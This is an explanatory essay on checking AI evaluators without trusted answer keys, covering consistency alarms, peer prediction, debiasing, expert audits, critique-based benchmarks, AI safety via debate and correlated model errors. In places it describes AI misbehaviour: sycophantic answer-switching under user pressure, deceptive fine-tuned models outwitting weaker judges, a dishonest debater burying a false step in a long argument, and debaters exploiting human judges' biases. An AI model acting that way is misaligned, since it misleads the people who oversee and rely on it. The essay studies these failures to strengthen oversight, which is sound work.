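| 4, 18, 3 | 4 of 6 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 4 |

Both graders are right at least two thirds of the time on every label, so an alarm set at 50% should not go off. The same key fits the first paper's counts of how often each pair of verdicts occurred, so the fuller version wouldn't trigger it either. The mistake may be in the calculation or the printed counts.

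Both graders did score badly against the experts' key. One was right on only 25% of the comparisons that the experts gave to model a, and the other on only 14% of the ties, but finding this out required an answer key. The mistake does not invalidate the method, because its steps are valid when someone carries them out correctly. Corrada-Emmanuel's claim that the alarm has no false positives depends on the steps being carried out correctly.

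### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm can't identify the faulty judge. In the ten-claim example, judge A might be perfect if eight claims are supported, and judge B if two are. Corrada-Emmanuel also acknowledges that the fault may lie in the test. Strictly, the alarm shows that no possible answer key would have every judge meeting the standard. That could also happen if the items had no single correct label, as with the Reddit comment that five people read in five ways. Consistency also can't show that a test measures anything useful.

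His method treats an expert's answer key as one more set of verdicts. If two machine judges agree well enough to pass, but adding the expert's key sets off the alarm, the expert may be wrong. With a quality-control set, by contrast, anyone who departs from its answers fails.

The most serious limit is that the alarm stays silent when every judge makes the same mistake. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) compares this kind of tool to a smoke alarm. The comparison is fair for the warnings, but it overstates how reassuring silence is. Most fires produce smoke, whereas an error shared by every judge produces no disagreement. A silent consistency alarm is therefore reassuring only to the extent that judges rarely err together.

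*Logic tools to make your AI safer*, the documentation for his NTQR software, describes the method as a way to "stop" infinite monitoring chains. The method does stop them when its alarm goes off, because anyone can redo the arithmetic without trusting another judge. If the alarm doesn't go off, the developer still needs some other reason to trust the judges. The documentation also warns that the software is for research and education and isn't a complete safety tool.

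A more modest use is in reporting human agreement. The experts who graded MT-Bench agreed about 80% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes that researchers also publish the highest accuracy the experts could have, given how often they disagree. For example, if two experts agree on 80 of 100 yes-or-no items, they can't both get more than 90 right.

### Judges that contradict themselves

A single judge can also give inconsistent answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test for such contradictions that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question twice, with the order reversed the second time.

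SAGE produces two scores. The first, local inconsistency, is the share of pairs on which the judge's preference changes when the order of the answers is swapped. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders, at least two of its six verdicts have to change. If the answers have a true ranking, the second score is also the fewest errors the judge can have made.

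The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the 13 judges tested, was inconsistent on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. On the hard version, an average of about 4.1 of its 30 verdicts per question would have had to change for the set to be consistent, so at least 14% of them were wrong. A complete run takes 19,500 verdicts and costs less than $7.

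Feng, Wang and colleagues also had 20 graduate students judge a sample, and found inconsistent verdicts on 33% of the hard pairs. They take this as evidence that human judgement is a poor gold standard. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the figure includes disagreement between people and can't be compared with how often a single model contradicts itself.

Judges that contradicted themselves more also made more errors on two benchmarks with human labels. The rank correlations across the 13 models were between 0.79 and 0.89, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. This is good evidence that inconsistency is a useful warning sign, though it relies on the human labels that SAGE was meant to do without. A consistent judge can still be useless. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect score on SAGE as long as no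 two answers had the same length.

De Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, tries to catch judges that don't know what they are doing. The developer supplies written criteria, and the evaluator labels an item, then produces a similar one that it claims deserves the same label. A program randomly checks either whether the parts of the new item match the original on each criterion, or whether the criteria as a whole give the same results. A bluffing evaluator can prepare for one check but not both, and de Wynter calculates that it passes *r* rounds with probability (1/4)$^r$, or about 1.6% for three rounds.

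In one experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini passed on 81% of items when given the right criteria, and on 28% when the items followed a different rule. De Wynter points out that when nobody knows the true criteria, the result holds only relative to the criteria the developer chose. For example, if those criteria count an announced cut as an actual cut, an evaluator that applies them faithfully will still pass.

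### Rewarding honest reports

Consistency checks take the judges' answers as given. Peer prediction is meant to give people an incentive to answer honestly, by scoring each person's report against other people's reports. The version that Miller and colleagues published in 2005 worked only if the organiser already knew how participants expected each other to answer. In 2004 the psychologist Dražen Prelec had proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which gets this information from the participants by asking each person to give an answer and also predict how many people will give each answer.

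Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out the scoring rule. Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the share of people who gave answer *k*, $\bar{y}_k$ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and $y_{r,k}$ the prediction of person *r*. If person *r* gave answer *a*, their score is

$$u_r = \ln\frac{\bar{x}_a}{\bar{y}_a} + \sum_k \bar{x}_k \ln\frac{y_{r,k}}{\bar{x}_k}$$

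The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second penalizes inaccurate predictions and is zero if the prediction is exactly right.

Suppose ten annotators judge the claim about the 400 jobs. Six choose "supported" and predict that 10% will choose "not supported". The other four notice that the cuts are only planned, choose "not supported" and predict that 30% will do the same. The geometric mean of all ten predictions for "not supported" is about 15.5%, but 40% of the annotators chose it.

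| Annotators | Answer | Score for answer | Score for prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Supported | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.62 |
| Four | Not supported | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.92 |

The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than the group predicted. The rule encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. An annotator who notices that the cuts are only planned will give a higher estimate of how many colleagues noticed than an annotator who missed it. She therefore expects the average prediction to underestimate how common her answer is, so she expects to score best by answering honestly. The argument assumes that the group is large, that its members have the same background beliefs, and that the others are honest too.

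It shows that people benefit from reporting what they believe, but their beliefs may be false. If doctors in 1980 had predicted that 1% of their colleagues would blame bacteria for ulcers, and 3% had done so, those 3% would have scored well. They would have scored just as well if they had blamed bad dreams and the predicted and actual percentages had been the same. The mirror problem of the error-rate methods also applies here, because the scores stay the same if everyone swaps "supported" and "not supported" in both their answers and their predictions.

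Mytsyk and colleagues used the rule to train a language model against sycophancy, the tendency to adopt whatever view the user seems to hold. They sampled several answers from the model to one true-or-false question and treated them as the respondents. Each response included a prediction of how the others would answer, and the response's score served as the reward. When a simulated user pressed the model to change its answer, it did so 4% of the time after training, compared with 23% before. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the training did not rely on knowing the correct answers.

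This is a useful result, but the theory may not explain it. Mytsyk and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that gives rare answers a larger reward and requires no predictions, and it reduced sycophancy too. Two variants of the truth serum designed for small groups did not, even though honest reporting is also stable under them. The team therefore conjectures that the larger reward for rare answers produces the effect. They also note that the rule is designed to elicit the model's own belief, not the correct answer, so a model that sincerely holds a false belief would be rewarded for keeping it.

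Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to written answers from several models. A further model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely model *t* is to give its answer $A_t$, before and after reading the answer $A_s$ from model *s*. Model *s* earns

$$\ln \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln \Pr(A_t)$$

If the expert's estimate rises from 20% to 50%, the reward is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. An honest and informative answer should help the expert predict what others will write, even if the expert couldn't have answered the question itself. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models have the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. When their prior beliefs differ, a similar result holds approximately if the group is large and varied enough.

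Peer prediction was tested on a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) after fine-tuning had made it less truthful. Rewards from an expert model with 135 million parameters restored most of the lost truthfulness. Ordinary machine judges did worse than guessing when they graded deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

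These results make the method promising where models become more capable than their judges. But it has the same weakness as the alarm. If two models have learned the same false claim from similar training data, each one's answer helps the expert predict the other's, so the method rewards both.

### When a judge's bias can be identified

A judge that reliably prefers long answers passes a consistency test, so developers often try to estimate the preference and subtract it. Whether the comparisons contain enough information to do this is a mathematical question. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, answer it for the usual model of pairwise judging. The probability that a judge prefers answer *a*, shown first, to answer *b* is

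$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa$$

Here $\theta$ is an answer's quality, *x* is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, *c* is the judge's bias towards elaboration, and $\kappa$ is its bias towards whichever answer comes first.

Suppose the terse answer has a quality of 2, the elaborate one has a quality of 1, and *c*, the judge's bias toward elaborate answers, is 1.5. Ignoring position, the judge treats the elaborate answer as if its quality were 2.5 and prefers it 62% of the time. The judge would do the same if it had no bias and the elaborate answer really had a quality of 2.5. If we add 1.5 to the quality of every elaborate answer and set *c* to zero, the predicted result of every comparison stays the same, so no number of comparisons can separate quality from bias. In 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that every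 value of *c* they tried fitted equally well, and that using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

Position bias is different because a developer can show a judge the same two answers in both orders. The quality of the answers stays fixed, so any systematic change in the verdicts must come from position.

The same idea can reveal a bias towards elaboration. The developer writes a terse and an elaborate version of each answer and has the judge compare them. Because both versions have the same content, the judge's preference shows the bias directly. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested authorship in a similar way. Researchers had worried that machine judges favour their own outputs, which also differ from others in style and quality. When the judges didn't know who had produced what, the preference disappeared.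 When quality was matched, labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

A paired design works only if the change doesn't affect the quality of the answers. Swapping the order of two answers or their author labels clearly doesn't. But a longer version of an answer may add a useful explanation, and the design would then count a justified preference for it as bias. Someone therefore has to read both versions and decide whether they are equally good.

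Even a judge that treats every model alike may leave their ranking undetermined. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, prove that pass-or-fail scores are enough to rank models if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for all of them and is more likely to pass a good answer than a bad one. With three or more grades, the ranking can remain open however much data there is. Suppose that a judge grades 100 answers from each of two models:

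| | Poor (1) | Fair (2) | Good (3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Model Y | 30 | 42 | 28 | 1.98 |

If the judge is accurate, X is slightly better. But if the judge calls 60% of good answers fair and makes no other mistakes, then X really has 50 good answers, 30 fair and 20 poor, averaging 2.3, while Y has 70 good and 30 poor, averaging 2.4. The grades are equally consistent with both possibilities.

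The remaining way to settle such cases is to use some answers that the developer trusts. Xu and colleagues suggest correcting a judge for elaboration only if the corrected ranking agrees with a few trusted comparisons at least as well as the original does. They ran 6,000 trials for each number of trusted comparisons they tested, and with ten or more, the rule never applied a harmful correction. But with 40, it applied a helpful correction only 59% of the time.

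The corrections can greatly raise or lower the share of best answers a judge identifies. On answers that the team had padded with empty elaboration, one small model identified 50% of the best answers before correction and 82% after. Correcting for length lowered the figure from 52% to 43% on SummEval, where human raters tended to give longer summaries better scores, and from 58% to 52% on a third dataset, Nectar. Xu and colleagues conclude that length is a legitimate sign of quality in Nectar. But Nectar's reference rankings came from GPT-4, which itself favors detailed answers, so the correction may have looked harmful only because the reference rankings had the same bias as the judge.

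## The view that the answer key should stay open to revision

The annotator who called the claim about the 400 jobs unsupported had one objection, that the firm had only announced the cuts. If the developer had shown this objection to the other two annotators, they would have had only one point to decide, which is much easier than labelling thousands of claims without a mistake.

Some researchers conclude that people should spend less effort writing complete answer keys and more settling disputes about them. Anyone, including the AI system being tested, could challenge a label, and the developer would change it if the challenger had the better case. The key would start out imperfect and improve through repeated correction, as thermometers did, in a process called epistemic iteration.

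### Experts working alone

The fullest test of this idea concerns research reports written by AI systems that search the web. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note that such a report can contain hundreds of claims, and checking a hard one can take hours because the evidence may be spread over several papers. They recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each with at least one first-author paper in the area. They preferred students to professors because senior researchers in their trials often paid less attention to detail.

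Each expert proposed six research questions, received reports on them from three AI systems, and chose one report from each system to check. The test set has 621 claims from 15 reports, which implies only five experts at three reports each. A second opinion was hard to get because even people from a neighbouring speciality tended to defer to the first annotator.

Huang and colleagues hid a quality-control set of 143 claims among the 621. They made 120 of these by planting an error in a real sentence from a report, copying the kinds of mistake that AI systems make. For example, they swapped the studies credited with two findings about soil bacteria, and changed "about one ARG per 1,000 bacterial cells" (ARG stands for antibiotic resistance gene) to one per 300. They checked every planted error by hand. The other 23 claims were meant to be true, so the team chose narrow statements with a citation,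 had a language model check that the source supported them, and then reviewed them.

The experts knew they had to pass hidden tests to be paid in full. Working alone, they got 60.8% of the hidden claims right.

### Auditing before scoring

Huang and colleagues then used a procedure they call audit-then-score:

1. An AI agent, the challenger, labels every claim.
2. Where its label differs from the key, it submits its evidence and a written argument.
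3. An auditor compares this with the argument recorded in the key and keeps the stronger one.
4. The developer updates the key and scores the challenger against the new version.

The same experts audited three agents, each stronger than the last. They knew that both they and the agents made mistakes, but they didn't know how good each agent was.

| Round | What the experts did | Accuracy on hidden claims |
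|---|---|---|
| 0 | Labelled alone | 60.8% |
| 1 | Audited a general search agent using GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | Audited the team's own fact-checking agent using GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | Audited the same fact-checking agent using GPT-5 | 90.9% |

*Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an Amazon Science post by members of the team, attributes the improvement to the difference between the two tasks. An expert working from scratch has to find and interpret the evidence before judging the claim, whereas an auditor compares two cases already written out.

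The experts were selective about which of the agents' answers they accepted. According to counts calculated from the published percentages, the experts began the first audit with 56 of the 143 hidden claims wrong. The agent had the right answer to 40 of those, and the experts accepted it for 32. The agent was wrong about 23 claims that the experts had right, and the experts switched to a wrong answer on only four of them. After the audit, the experts had 115 claims right, compared with 104 for the agent alone.

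Auditing also took less of the experts' time than labelling. The first round took about two thirds of it, and the three audits together took the rest, because the number of claims needing their attention fell from 621 to 182. Auditing only some of the disputes would have saved more time. In a simulation, auditing three quarters of them gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, but auditing one quarter gave only 76.2%.

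Huang and colleagues also tried replacing the human auditor with an agent. Three agents labelled the claims separately, then each audited the other two's answers. In every pairing, the answers were more accurate after the audit than before it. A weak agent auditing a strong one did about as well as the reverse, which suggested to the team that the available evidence matters more than the auditor's skill. They plan to leave most future updates to agents and to bring experts back once more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

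### What the hidden set can show

About five in six of the hidden claims were false. Huang and colleagues score their fact-checkers on two labels, "supported" and "unsupported", and count inconclusive claims as unsupported. If they scored the hidden claims the same way, answering "unsupported" every time would have got 120 of 143 right, or 83.9%. They describe the intended mix as four unsupported claims to each supported one, which would give 80%. Both figures are far above the experts' score when working alone. The higher figure is also above the experts' score in the first audit and two claims short of their score in the second.

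The experts' poor start was still a real failure. They misjudged 56 claims, and at most 23 of those could have been supported claims, so they accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors.

The rise to 90.9% is harder to interpret. Experts who had watched agents find fault after fault might simply have become more suspicious, which would raise their accuracy on this set but not on ordinary claims. Excluding the planted errors, only 27% of the test claims are unsupported according to the final key, so always answering "unsupported" would be right for only about that share of them. After the last audit, the experts still had 13 hidden claims wrong. If all 13 were supported claims, the experts were rejecting more than half of the supported claims in the hidden set. Separate accuracy figures for supported and unsupported claims would show whether this happened. The experts also saw the same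 claims in every round, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again.

The hidden set needs validating too. A month after the last audit, the experts saw each hidden claim with an explanation of how the team had made it, and they agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers. This is weaker than an independent check, because the experts knew which answer the team wanted. It is also close to circular, because the team had used the same set to grade the experts. But an expert who learns that someone swapped two studies can open both papers and see whether the swap made the sentence false. Their agreement is therefore more reliable for planted errors than for claims that are supposed to be true, where the expert would have to rule out contrary evidence elsewhere.

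### Mistakes that nobody disputes

Challengers have found errors in existing keys. SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, labels as true the statement that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study given as evidence found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it reported a rare mutation that may raise the risk. Huang and colleagues' agent disagreed with SciFact on 29 of 188 claims, and in 12 of those cases the evidence in SciFact didn't justify the label. On another dataset, ExpertQA, experts who couldn't see either answer agreed with the agent on 28 of 30 disputed claims. But they were allowed to use language models, so their verdicts may not have been fully independent of the agent's.

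Audits can't correct a mistake that the challenger shares. In the first audit, the experts and the agent were both wrong about 16 hidden claims, and the experts corrected none of them. Because there were only two labels, the experts and the agent had given the same wrong answer, so there was nothing to dispute.

This also distorts the challenger's score. On the hidden claims, the first agent's true accuracy was 104 out of 143, or 72.7%. With two labels, it matched the experts' original answers on only 80 claims, so it would have scored 55.9% against the unrevised key. It matched the experts' revised answers on 116 claims, including 20 where both the agent and the experts were wrong, so it would have scored 81.1% after the audit. The audit made the key more accurate and reduced the error in the agent's score, from about 17 points too low to about 8 points too high.

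The best argument for keeping the key open is that a later challenger with different weaknesses can dispute the remaining errors, but this depends on finding challengers that don't all make the same mistakes. If the key can change, researchers also have to report which version they used for each score, as Huang and colleagues recommend. Otherwise nobody can compare this year's result with last year's.

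### Correct until a critic succeeds

An evaluation can go further and do without an answer key. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider models so capable that people can no longer write hard enough questions or verify whole answers. A mathematician may be unable to confirm that a 50-page proof is valid, but can still check whether one step fails for the reason a critic gives. The paper therefore treats an answer as correct, and calls it "critique-resilient", if no critic points to an error that a verifier with limited time and resources confirms.

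They tested this on mathematics, with models writing the questions as well as the answers:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer to it.
2. Every other model looks for faults in both. If the judges uphold a single objection, the question is dropped.
3. Another model answers the question. If it can't, the question's author wins.
4. The author either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or claims that it contains a specific error or a gap that prevents anyone from checking it.
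5. The two models can debate that claim, and the models not involved then vote on it. If they aren't unanimous, people decide.

The results produce a ranking. The probability that model *b* wins when it answers question *i* by model *a* is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_b-\alpha_a-\delta_{a,i})}}$$

where $\beta_b$ is *b*'s strength at answering, $\alpha_a$ is *a*'s strength at setting questions and finding faults, and $\delta_{a,i}$ allows some of *a*'s questions to be harder than others. If $\beta_b$ is 2 and the other two numbers are each 0.5, *b* wins about 73% of the time. If the question is harder, with a $\delta_{a,i}$ of 2.5, *b* wins only 27% of the time. The formula gives authors one number for both of their tasks because the results can't separate them. When an answer survives, the question may have been easy or the author may have missed an error.

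Marro and colleagues ran the procedure on eight models and 44 branches of mathematics. In 1,897 of the 2,464 pairings of a question with an answerer, the question passed the check, and the answerer won 1,226 of those. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale did much better than four older or smaller models. Rank correlations between these results and scores on three mathematics competitions were between 0.82 and 0.85.

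These correlations are less impressive than they look because the competitions also put the same four models far ahead of the other four. A method that could only tell these two groups apart, and ordered the models within each at random, would have an average rank correlation of about 0.76 with any ranking that separates the groups. More usefully, a ranking fitted to some of the questions correctly predicted 92% of outcomes on the others, compared with 65% for a prediction based only on how often answerers win.

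The evidence that weak judges are good enough has a similar problem. Rankings barely changed when models as weak as GPT-3.5 replaced people as the final judges, but people had ruled on only 61 claims in the main experiment, so there was little to change. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, judged only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers to the questions correct, yet agreed with 95% of its verdicts on critiques. However, nearly all of the critics' objections to answers were sound. When the panel of models was unanimous, it upheld 566 objections and rejected 10, so a judge that upheld everything would have agreed with it in 98% of those cases. A harder test would include many objections that are plausible but false.

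Marro and colleagues acknowledge that correctness, as they define it, depends on the critics, the verifier and the budget, and that an answer which survives today may fail against a better critic tomorrow. They regard this as an advantage, because developers can rerun the old questions with new critics. Peirce also defined truth by what survives inquiry, but he meant inquiry carried as far as it could go, whereas theirs may stop after one reading. All the models examine each question and the answer given by the model that wrote it, but only that model examines the other models' answers, so a weak model can let a bad answer through.

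Some bad answers survived. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and judged 4.2% of them contradictory. The rate was between 14% and 19% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% among the four strongest models. The low rate among the strongest models is encouraging, but comparing their answers can't detect errors they share.

The method also requires errors that someone can point to, so it works better for the claim about the 400 jobs than for a label of "toxic".

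### Why a debate could be easier to judge

An older proposal uses disputes to train models as well as to test them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system made the most true and useful statements, and each system is trained to win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

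One of their examples shows how a judge could settle a question that is too big to answer alone. Suppose Alice claims that there are 180 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. The judge doesn't want to test a thousand numbers, so Alice has to say how many of the primes are below 512 and how many are above. Her two figures must add up to 180, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to divide that range in half again. After ten divisions, she is making a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 1,001 is prime. The judge finds that 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13, and Alice loses.

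The judge only had to add pairs of numbers and test one of them. Each doubling of the range adds one more step, so the method works even for ranges that nobody could search. Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. A judge who can do no more than check proposed answers quickly can settle problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which includes every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy, because people aren't algorithms and trained models don't play perfectly.

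The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a machine as the judge. The judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

The theory also assumed a very powerful honest debater. To expose Alice, Bob has to know how many primes are in each half, which may take enormous work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest one can use far more.

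### Arguments too long to fault

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a more serious difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many subclaims that are hard to check, one of which is false. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the opponent may be unable to find the false one even knowing that it exists.

Suppose Alice gives a 100-step argument for a false conclusion. Bob is sure the conclusion is false, but every step looks plausible to him. The rules require him to challenge one step, and if he guesses, he has a 1% chance of picking the bad one. Otherwise he challenges a sound step, Alice defends it successfully, and the judge decides for her. Bob always knew which step to challenge in the example of the primes, but he might not in a long argument about medicine or economics.

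In the 2025 paper, Alice, now called the prover, still divides the argument into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each one. Alice then has to choose a subclaim and argue that his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

In the example, Bob can give each step a 99% probability of being correct. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. He can therefore doubt the conclusion without finding the flaw. Alice gains little by showing that one sound step should get 100% instead of 99%.

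However, Bob might give the same estimates for an argument whose 100 steps are all correct. The paper therefore assumes "stability", meaning roughly that a good argument's conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences in the estimates. Without this assumption, an honest estimator can still defeat an incorrect argument, but some correct arguments may fail too. For a safety check, rejecting a correct argument is better than accepting an incorrect one, although a developer would lose the answers to some hard questions.

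### Human judges and debating style

These results assume a judge who rules correctly on the last small question, but people may also respond to how a debater argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people, each of whom read one debate between two language models about a detective story. One model accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The participants knew the story only from what the debaters told them, and they earned a small bonus for choosing correctly.

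In most of the debates, one side used a technique intended to exploit a bias. The four techniques were speaking at greater length, using jargon, including fallacies and relying on people's tendency to cling to the first thing they hear. Sometimes the side accusing the culprit used the technique, and sometimes the other side did. On average, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

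The average probably overstates the effect in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues tested each manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. The longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, which a judge could reasonably count. Only one side used a technique, whereas in training both debaters would learn whatever wins. The effects might then cancel out, or the debate might become a contest of style that gives the judge little evidence about who is right.

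Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments which found that debate can help judges who lack expertise or information. The new result is compatible with that, because it compares debates only with each other, not with the absence of debate. It does show that debate doesn't inherently favor the truth, since the same technique could help either side. A model trained to persuade might sway an auditor of an answer key in the same way.

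The participants also had a broader task than a judge has in the theory. They had to weigh six speeches and decide who was guilty, whereas the judge of the argument about primes only had to test the number 1,001. If the detective debate had ended with a narrower question, such as whether a suspect had a key to the locked room, the participants could have looked for the sentence that answered it. Style would probably have mattered less, but one of the debaters would first have had to find the fact that decided the case.

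## Do judges make the same mistakes?

A vote corrects one judge's mistake only if most of the other judges get that item right. Consistency tests such as no-knowledge alarms detect a mistake only if another answer conflicts with it. Both methods therefore depend on how often judges are wrong about the same items. Researchers can measure this wherever they have trustworthy answers from another source.

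### A misconception that everyone shares

Suppose several judges label claims "supported" or "not supported". One claim in ten involves a misconception they all share, such as treating announced cuts as completed ones, and they all get it wrong. On the other claims, each judge is independently right 90% of the time. A single judge is therefore right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all claims. If five judges vote, the majority is right on 99.1% of the ordinary claims, an improvement Condorcet's theorem predicts. That makes it right on 89.2% of all claims. Adding more judges brings this figure closer to 90% but never past it.

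The five judges are unanimous on about 63% of the claims, and 16% of those unanimous verdicts are wrong. When at least one judge dissents, the majority is wrong only 2% of the time, because claims that mislead all five judges produce unanimous verdicts. A developer who kept only the unanimous labels to get a more accurate answer key would raise the key's error rate from 10.8% to 15.8%.

The problem can't be detected from agreement statistics. If the judges had all been right about that tenth of the claims, they could have cast the same votes, with the same kappa, but a single judge would have scored 91% and the five together 99.2%.

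With some correct answers, a developer can calculate the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they always coincide. In this example, each judge is wrong on 19% of claims, and any two are both wrong on 10.9%, compared with 3.6% if their mistakes were independent. The correlation is about 0.47. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\rho$ among *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

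$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more judges can't raise that number above $1/\rho$, or about 2.1. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, so it doesn't directly predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

### When most people are wrong

Human majorities can be wrong about plain facts. According to *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, most people think that Los Angeles is west of Reno, Nevada, but it is east. In a pilot test reported in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), only 30% of people knew that Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique.

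Experts can make a shared mistake worse by voting. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to estimate the prices of 90 modern artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for each of them.

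These examples show that majority errors happen, but not how often. Prelec and colleagues chose general-knowledge questions so that the majority in the pilot was wrong on about half of them. Their geography questions asked whether each American state's largest city was its capital, which is easy to get wrong when the capital is a smaller city.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to find the right answer when most people are wrong. As in the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more common than people predicted, which the researchers call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

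The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be outvoted.

Suppose 60% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia weren't the capital, and 90% would if it were. People who know these two figures but aren't certain of the answer will predict something between them. If they predict 75% on average and only 60% say "yes", then "no" gets 40% of the votes instead of the predicted 25%, so the method picks "no". When Prelec and colleagues asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, "yes" was both the majority answer and more common than people had predicted.

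Giving more weight to confident voters doesn't solve the problem, because people who were wrong about Philadelphia were about as confident as those who were right. Prelec and colleagues also constructed a case in which perfectly rational voters cast the same votes with the same confidence on two questions with different correct answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence could get both right.

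They tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. For art, the method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

The method needs people's predictions to contain information, as its weaker result on general knowledge illustrates. On 81% of those questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, which gave the method little information to use. People can also manipulate the result by giving false predictions, although rewarding them according to their truth serum scores is meant to discourage this.

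The method also fails when the available evidence is misleading or nobody has the missing information. If all five judges treat announced cuts as completed ones, they all choose "supported". If any of them expects even one dissenter, "supported" is more common than predicted, so the method picks that wrong answer. It can find the right answer when only a minority of judges know it, but it can't exceed the 90% limit when none of them do.

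### How far models share their mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, 71 models answered questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the second, 349 models answered questions that usually had ten options, and the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models that were both wrong agreed more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also made more similar errors, after allowing for company and other shared features.

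*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures similarity with a score related to kappa. The score compares how often two models agree with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, their expected agreement by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, the score is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

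Goel and colleagues found that among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. They also had nine machine judges mark 39 models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

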